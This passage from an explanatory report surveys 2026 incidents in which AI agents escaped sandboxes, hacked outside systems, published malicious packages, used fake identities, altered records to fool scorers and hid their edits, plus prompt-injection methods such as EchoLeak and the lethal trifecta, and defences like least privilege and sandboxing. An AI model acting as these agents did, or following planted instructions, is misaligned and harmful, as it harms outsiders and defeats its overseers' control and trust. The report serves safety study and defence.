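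The agents also organized themselves, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others and having some recruit agents for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained alterations, all small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

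The three investigators had a few days to study an enormous volume of messages and relied on software to sort them. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Even so, their account is unusually well documented, because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what agents read, wrote and did.

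### Claude breaks into outside systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. In August, the company found a fourth incident in transcripts that its search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. On September 9, in an assessment of the models' alignment, Anthropic reported that this search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

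All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave it access. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
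| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name. In the worst run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and used a password leaked by one of the systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing more malicious software |
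| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test shut it down, searched for others and broke into a real company's systems | It recognized that the company was real and stopped |

PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package within an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. The damage was therefore smaller than it would have been if ordinary programmers had installed the package, but this was due to luck rather than anything the model did.

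### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a related incident on July 28, when its monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

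Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These events were not independent, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left behind.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer, a volunteer or employee who approves changes, to accept the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

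AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't need to escape. Nobody had instructed them either to deceive people or not to. AISI had thought that a model with safety training wouldn't need to be told not to.

### Unintended actions outside hacking tests

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further cases from its evaluations and its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that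 Claude also filed visa forms during tests.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. They matter because of the tasks that produced them. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but added that people give agents vague tasks every day.

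### Why the agents overstepped

Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete because files were inaccessible, a target had gone offline, or the intended solution didn't exist. Anthropic tested how much this mattered by resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after changing what it has read. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began at the moment the model lost its target, it gave up within four turns every time. When the replay began later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to stop therefore helps most when it comes early. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to stop, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

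Some of AISI's agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behavior. Training may explain why agents respond to obstacles this way. If a reinforcement learning task is flawed, the model may earn its score by cheating, which is called reward hacking. This habit can spread to other situations.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment that provides the best evidence for this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat or had already cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave as much. In a later simulation based on the attack on Hugging Face, a version of Claude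 Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

The comparison gives good reason to think that reward hacking can cause such attacks, but it doesn't show that reward hacking caused the real ones, where the training was different. However, OpenAI reports that its internal model was trained during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so training may have taught that model to look for both.

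Agents also become more persistent within a single run. Anthropic inserted into the Mythos 5 transcript a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after one further turn of its own work, and 40% after three. With no reminder, it never stopped. An instruction given at the start of a task that lasts hours may therefore have little effect on the model by the end.

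Anthropic attributes two further faults to the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. During the incident, it clearly judged only 1% of the evidence to come from real systems. Other copies of the model judged 79% to be real when shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The internal research model showed a smaller bias, labelling 31% of the evidence as real during the incident and 66% when it saw each piece separately.

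Anthropic defines recklessness as a willingness to keep pursuing a task when doing so could cause harm. In one replay, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of runs, and in about 88% when the signs were stronger. But it went ahead about 45% of the time in both conditions. Only an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

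Unclear scope mattered more for Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. In replays from the original transcript, it acted against the company in about 69% of runs. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate. A notice on the company's system stating that access was forbidden reduced it to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless browsing or reading of data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

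The prompts in Anthropic's incidents had a related flaw. They included a statement that Claude had no internet access, but no instruction to stay off the internet. When the statement turned out to be false, Claude had no rule to follow about internet use, and it had some reason to think that whatever it could reach was part of the exercise.

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if its partner's tests had been properly isolated. Poor isolation doesn't explain the incidents at AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access, or at OpenAI, whose agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get through the barrier.

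Commercial pressure may have contributed too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The other was trained without those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing those tasks a mistake. A related experiment supports this view. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, while a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8.

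### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation. Claude repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning, and it attacked real systems that it mistook for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognized a real company.

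By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both weak operational security and the models' misalignment. In September, it withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. According to Mills, OpenAI similarly first treated the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security breach, but later came to see it as one instance of a wider tendency among models to resort to misaligned methods when a task is hard.

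The experiments support Anthropic's revision. Stronger evidence that the situation was real did not make Mythos 5 attack less often, as it should have if the model had attacked only because of an honest mistake. The case in which the internal model stopped also looks less encouraging now. When Anthropic replayed that model from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its original decision to stop may have been luck, although a model with repeated chances to stop could still do so eventually.

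There is much less evidence that the models knew the truth and hid it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words suggested that the model sometimes registered the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic regards their results as inconclusive on their own.

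The operational and alignment explanations are compatible. The open connection gave the models an opportunity, and their training affected what they did with it. An organization that fixed only the connection would still have a model prepared to harm outsiders the next time a barrier failed, while an organization that improved only the model would be relying on it to behave well in every situation, including untested ones.

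Anthropic then tried to reproduce the behavior in new simulations. It gave models a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It then counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
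|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Anthropic emphasizes the improvement from Mythos 5 to the next two models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But both did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the results don't show steady progress. Anthropic also warns against using the results to rank models precisely.

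It also warns against reading the percentages as rates for real use, because another AI system ran each simulation and tried to provoke misconduct, and nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that attacks only when it is right about this may pose little danger, but Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion on the real internet. An agent's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor reason for it to set aside its limits.

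### How much the tests show about ordinary agents

The companies had switched off their products' usual safeguards for the hacking tests, and Anthropic found that this made a large difference. Its filters for detecting hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, would have stopped the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but it would have blocked only 7% of the internal model's actions. The findings suggest that customers who use Claude with its safeguards face much less risk of such attacks.

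They are also a reason to have safeguards. If strong models are safe to use mainly because other software restrains them, removing that software would make them dangerous well before they become superintelligent. The hacking filters reacted partly to instructions that openly described an attack. An instruction to fill in a form or tidy a database doesn't describe an attack, so the filters would be much less likely to react to it.

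The companies that chose to remove safeguards also put others at risk. Hugging Face, the users whose images leaked and the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no part in that decision.

A second reason for doubt is that an agent told to hack something can be expected to hack, which explains a good deal of the incidents' severity. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But the tendency to overstep boundaries also appears in other kinds of work. Anthropic simulated software engineering, data engineering and server maintenance tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, so training can reduce the problem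 a great deal. The cases disclosed in October and the deletion of Lemkin's database also involved no hacking task, though none did harm on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also seem to have had no goals of their own. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Those incidents therefore differ from stories in which an AI system secretly plans to seize power. Anthropic's findings fit the other incidents less well. Some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed their own chances of passing to help others cheat, and the agent in AISI's tests tried to hide what it had done when challenged. Anthropic's assessment did not include the AISI incident, although the agent used an Anthropic model.

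An agent can harm people without having a goal of its own. An agent working on an app for Lemkin deleted the database. If an agent breaks into outsiders' systems, they suffer the same loss whether it is seeking power or trying to get a passing score. A narrow goal tends to limit the damage, because the agent has no reason to continue once it has succeeded. But an agent with an impossible task never succeeds, and may keep trying other methods until it runs out of time.

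Present agents sometimes cross boundaries when a task is blocked, and if they have the skills and access, they can seriously harm people who have nothing to do with the task. The evidence supports this claim, but not the most alarming headlines. Nobody has measured how often agents cross boundaries at work. The conditions are probably common, since the first attempt at OpenAI began when the agent couldn't open the links in an otherwise normal spreadsheet.

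## Agents hijacked or misused by people

The agents in those incidents overstepped without anyone manipulating them, but people also deliberately use agents to cause harm. A hijacker plants instructions where someone else's agent will read them, usually to the detriment of that agent's user. A misuser directly instructs an agent to do something that harms other people. Training a model to refuse criminal requests helps mainly against misuse, because a hijacker's request can look like an ordinary task, such as forwarding an email.

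### Why prompt injection works

In an agent's prompt, the instructions and whatever the tools have returned form one stream of text. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI, describes hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem, which arises whenever a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

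In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the weakness to the trait that makes models useful, their ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects other input, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the surname is never run as a command. A language model has no separate input for instructions. Developers can mark which parts of a prompt came from the user and train the model to give them priority, which makes attacks fail more often. But this priority is a learned tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that overcomes it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* notes that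 OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

As a harmless example, suppose an outsider invites the calendar agent's user to a book club, and the event description ends with a line asking any assistant that handles the calendar to add the word "cake" to every event on Friday. Later the user edits an appointment, and the agent calls `list_events` to look for conflicts. The harness adds all the events to the prompt, including the book club's description. The prompt now contains two requests, and the model has to judge from wording, position and markings which one its user made. If it treats the outsider's request as part of the job, it calls `update_event` and adds "cake" to Friday's events. The outsider needed no access to the calendar and no technical skill.

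### The lethal trifecta

This agent could fulfil a request for the week's appointments, which would be more serious than a request for cake. It has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can reach such an agent may be able to make it steal its user's data.

Removing any one of the three elements prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to reveal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or has no way to send the data out. This is more dependable than training or filters because it doesn't depend on how well the model recognizes a trick. Limiting the calendar agent to free and busy hours would remove two of the three elements, since it would hide both the medical appointment and the text of invitations from outsiders.

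Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files, had all three elements in 2025. That June, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material, follow the instructions, and include the material in the web address of an image. Loading the image would send the material to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security's attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.

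Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said that it had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows only that such a theft was possible in a widely used product. Willison lists it among more than a dozen similar flaws in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others, and reports that the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a company can fix only its own product. Users who connect one company's email tool to another's web browser may assemble the trifecta themselves, and no single supplier could then notice it.

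Developers can also easily overlook ways for data to leave a system, such as the image in EchoLeak. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that Claude could visit to prevent data theft. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had found a gap in the restriction and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal ChatGPT accounts in June, limits outgoing network requests more strictly. OpenAI recommends it only for people at elevated risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

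The trifecta rule addresses only data theft. A hijacked agent with no way to send data out can still delete files, approve a bad change to a program or give its user false information. OpenAI warns that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode. The next section covers designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### How often hijacking succeeds

CAISI's tests, published in January 2025, showed that the success rate of hijacking depends heavily on the attacker. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks in which the agent comes across planted instructions while doing legitimate work. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks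 for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although CAISI had not designed them for those.

Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. CAISI tested five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and found an average success rate of 57% on the first attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some attacks must have kept failing however often CAISI repeated them. The averages also don't show how harmful the successful attacks were. Stealing the files worked less often than most of the other tasks but would have harmed the victim far more than a stray email.

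Those figures are for a 2024 model and a small team of attackers. Public competitions have since brought in many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 60,000 policy violations, a success rate of about 3%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for $40,000 in prizes. Each participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. The goal was harder than in the earlier competition because, in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user no sign of it in its final message. In one scenario, an assistant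 checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess. However, the competition didn't test attacks that adapt over several exchanges with an agent.

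More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and the rate of successful attacks was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are, so customers can't expect the problem to disappear just because models become more capable.

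Companies that have trained their models specifically against hijacking have made real progress in 2026. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, turned the attacks that worked on many models into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that on this benchmark an attacker who gets 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

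However, a benchmark of known attacks makes models look safer than they are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. By September its rate was 4.8% on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new attacks may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had also started testing its models with filters that pass some requests to an older model.

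Anthropic also tested its models against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures and had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Shade got 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario. The browser test used 10 attempts per scenario, with attacks that professional testers had developed against an older Claude model.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
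|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade, with a filter for planted instructions | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, without extra safeguards | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing, with checks on incoming text and on actions | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The benchmark's attacks almost never worked on the model, but the stronger version of Shade, an attacker that had prepared for that model, succeeded in nearly every coding scenario. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because real attackers can seldom practise on their exact target, and each attempt risks detection. The test still shows that the model has weaknesses the benchmark doesn't reveal.

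The coding results also suggest that a safeguard against misuse left coding users more exposed to hijacking, a problem Anthropic says it is working on. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends suspected hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered, and failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the filter decided which requests each model received.

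New models do not always resist prompt injection better than their predecessors. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. It criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline, and found similar declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

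The most optimistic result comes from a test of a complete product, Claude Code. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack it while its automatic checks were on, and none succeeded. Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the checks could catch every malicious software package. The test also doesn't rule out a low success rate. Even if the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would produce no successes in 720 attempts about 6% of the time.

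Even a low success rate matters because attackers can repeat an attack with little effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes them. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would hijack one agent on average. Willison argues that in security, stopping even 99% of attacks is a failing grade, since an attacker will look for the 1% that work. The acceptable rate depends on what a hijacked agent can do. One success in a thousand is tolerable if the agent can only add events to a calendar, but not if it can pay invoices.

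### People who misuse agents

Developers train their models to refuse malicious requests, and this works fairly well but not completely. Without additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests to write or run code, such as building malware, and 85.7% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. It also completed 98.4% of legitimate security tasks, so it was not refusing everything that sounded dangerous. A persistent user can rephrase a refused request or split it into parts that look innocent.

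Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes how hackers used Claude Code that year against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and gave Claude the work in small pieces. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

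Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025, closed the accounts and notified victims. Anthropic is the only source for the estimate of Claude's share of the work, and it has some interest in presenting its models as powerful because it sells both AI models and tools for defending against them. The basic finding is still credible because it embarrassed Anthropic, whose safeguards had failed to prevent the break-ins.

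A year later, such use was no longer rare. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September 2026. The FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

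### What agents made possible and what they made cheaper

In the attacks that governments and companies have observed, agents mostly do familiar things faster and at lower cost. The NCSC said that the recent attacks differed from earlier ones only in being faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The espionage group also relied largely on existing hacking tools. Its innovation was to have a few people supervise work that would once have needed a team.

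Lower costs can still change who gets attacked. Suppose an attempted break-in costs $1,000 in skilled labour and has a 1% chance of bringing in $20,000. The expected return is $200, so a criminal would leave the target alone. If an agent cuts the cost to $50, the attempt becomes profitable with the same method and odds. Small organizations, which tend to have the weakest defences, may become targets even if they were never worth a hacker's time before.

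Hijacking is new in a stricter sense. Before assistants could read email and act on it, nobody could rob a company by writing an English sentence that its software would follow. Criminals have long tricked employees with similar messages, but an employee reads one email at a time and may become suspicious, whereas the same sentence can work on every copy of an agent.

After testing Astra, OpenAI classified its hacking ability as "Critical", the first time one of the company's models has reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run simulated social media campaigns, including one to discourage people from voting, on which it scored 29.5 out of 32. Claude also played the social media users,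 so the score measures how well the model can organize a campaign, not whether it would persuade real people. The fully trained model refused the task.

### Whether open-weight models make safeguards pointless

One objection is that safeguards on commercial models only inconvenience honest users. Serious attackers can avoid these refusals by downloading an open-weight model, running it on their own machines and training it to stop refusing. No company can then see what they are doing or close their account. The NCSC reported that some attackers do use cheap open models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the hacking filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless work.

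This objection doesn't apply to hijacking, because the victim chooses the model that the attacker has to deceive. An attacker with an open model can't switch off the safeguards on someone else's agent, and practising on an open model seems to be of limited help. Dziemian and colleagues tested attacks that had worked against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL on other models. None worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, although they worked far more often on other open models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Someone who wants to hijack the most resistant agents is therefore better off practising on a resistant model, whose developer has a chance to notice.

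The choice of model also affects how vulnerable users are to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites the agency's earlier finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, including for running malware and giving away login details. A business that picks a cheap open model for its agents may have to spend some of the savings on protecting them.

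The objection is partly right about misuse, because a refusal protects the public only if the attacker can't get equivalent help elsewhere. For simple fraud or routine hacking, an open model may be good enough. Safeguards matter more for abilities that open models don't yet have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes offering Fable to everyone with strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while requiring organizations to apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Defenders can then use the strongest abilities to find and repair flaws before most attackers have anything comparable.

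Attackers' behaviour suggests that commercial models are worth protecting. In 2025 a state-backed group with presumably ample resources chose Claude Code over the available open models, even though Anthropic, an American company, could discover the campaign. The NCSC also found attackers using illicitly resold access to commercial models, which few would buy if free models worked just as well for the purpose. Because the 2025 campaign ran on Anthropic's service, the company could end it and warn the victims. If the group had used an open model on its own machines, the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

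How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Once an open model has the same ability, protection has to come from the systems under attack. The NCSC found that good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks, which suggests that organizations could put much of that protection in place now.

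## Restricting what an agent can reach and do

Training can make hijacking and misconduct rarer, but it cannot rule them out. Other safeguards are enforced by separate software, so they work regardless of what the model decides. If an agent has no password for the payroll system, a malicious email cannot get it to change a salary there. These limits are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs, because nobody knows in advance exactly which actions a task will need.

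### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires, applies both to the tools an agent can call and to the systems behind those tools. A limit in the system itself is harder to evade because it still applies if the agent reaches that system another way.

The calendar agent needs far less access than its three tools give it. Its developers could limit `list_events` to free and busy hours, `update_event` to changing an event's time, and `send_email` to people attending the event that moved. The agent then couldn't delete an entry or email strangers. But an agent that sees only "busy" can't tell a medical appointment from a gym session and may move the wrong one, unless the user marks some events as fixed.

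Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read files in a private project and publish their contents in a public one. If the agent had only had access to the public project, it could not have leaked the private files.

Agents get access through credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens. In *NIST RFI Response*, a submission to the US standards agency from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) criticizes the common practice of giving agents broad credentials that last indefinitely. Anyone who hijacks such an agent gains access to every account it holds credentials for. Mallah proposes permissions that name the allowed actions, expire by default and cannot be passed on by the agent. Mallah also proposes that users be able to stop an agent and revoke all its credentials in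 one place.

Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to an attacker if they leak. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents, according to OpenAI. If those credentials had been valid for only an hour, they would probably have been useless by the time the agent found them. But the service that issues credentials can also be attacked. In June, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in how its package service renewed tokens to turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's.

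The main drawback of least privilege is that someone has to decide what each task needs. When an agent finds partway through a task that it lacks access to something, as Claude did with the expense policy, it has to stop and ask. Users can avoid these interruptions by granting too much access at the start, and many will. Temporary access to one folder is a reasonable compromise, provided someone reads the request before approving it.

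### Sandboxes and network limits

Least privilege limits what an agent may do in the systems it uses, while a sandbox limits which systems its actions can affect. The common kind of sandbox that uses the fewest resources is a container, which separates programs that share one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it shares fewer parts that a program could attack, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. Network limits block all outside connections or allow only approved addresses. A program outside the sandbox can also attach credentials to approved requests, so the agent never holds them.

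A sandbox can make an agent more convenient to use, because the agent can act freely inside it and asks for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. That figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

A sandbox would do little to make the calendar agent safer, because the agent does its damage through connections it is supposed to have. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send out confidential data in a plausible message. The sandbox would stop the agent from exploring the office network, which is useful, but it would not have stopped Bob from learning the diagnosis.

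### What the 2026 incidents taught about isolation

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their sandboxes through OpenAI's package service, which every sandbox could reach and which had internet access. They also shared a credential for the service, so they could create their first message board without exploiting a software flaw.

A few days before the attack, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths that agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. The day after the tests resumed, agents were leaving messages in folder names and had reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI later removed the service from that research environment, which was the safer repair because it did not depend on finding every flaw.

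A stronger sandbox would not have been enough. On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but it then got around them through the package service. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent controls. Three independent barriers that each fail in 1% of attempts will all fail together once in a million attempts, but if all three rely on the same faulty service, they can fail together about once in a hundred.

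An agent with permission to read the web can sometimes change things on it too. In May, some OpenAI agents had internet access through a controlled cache, a service that fetches web pages. They used exposed credentials to create a code repository on Hugging Face and set up a small application there. Restricting an agent to reading requires a technical block on submitting data, not just a label that describes the connection as browsing.

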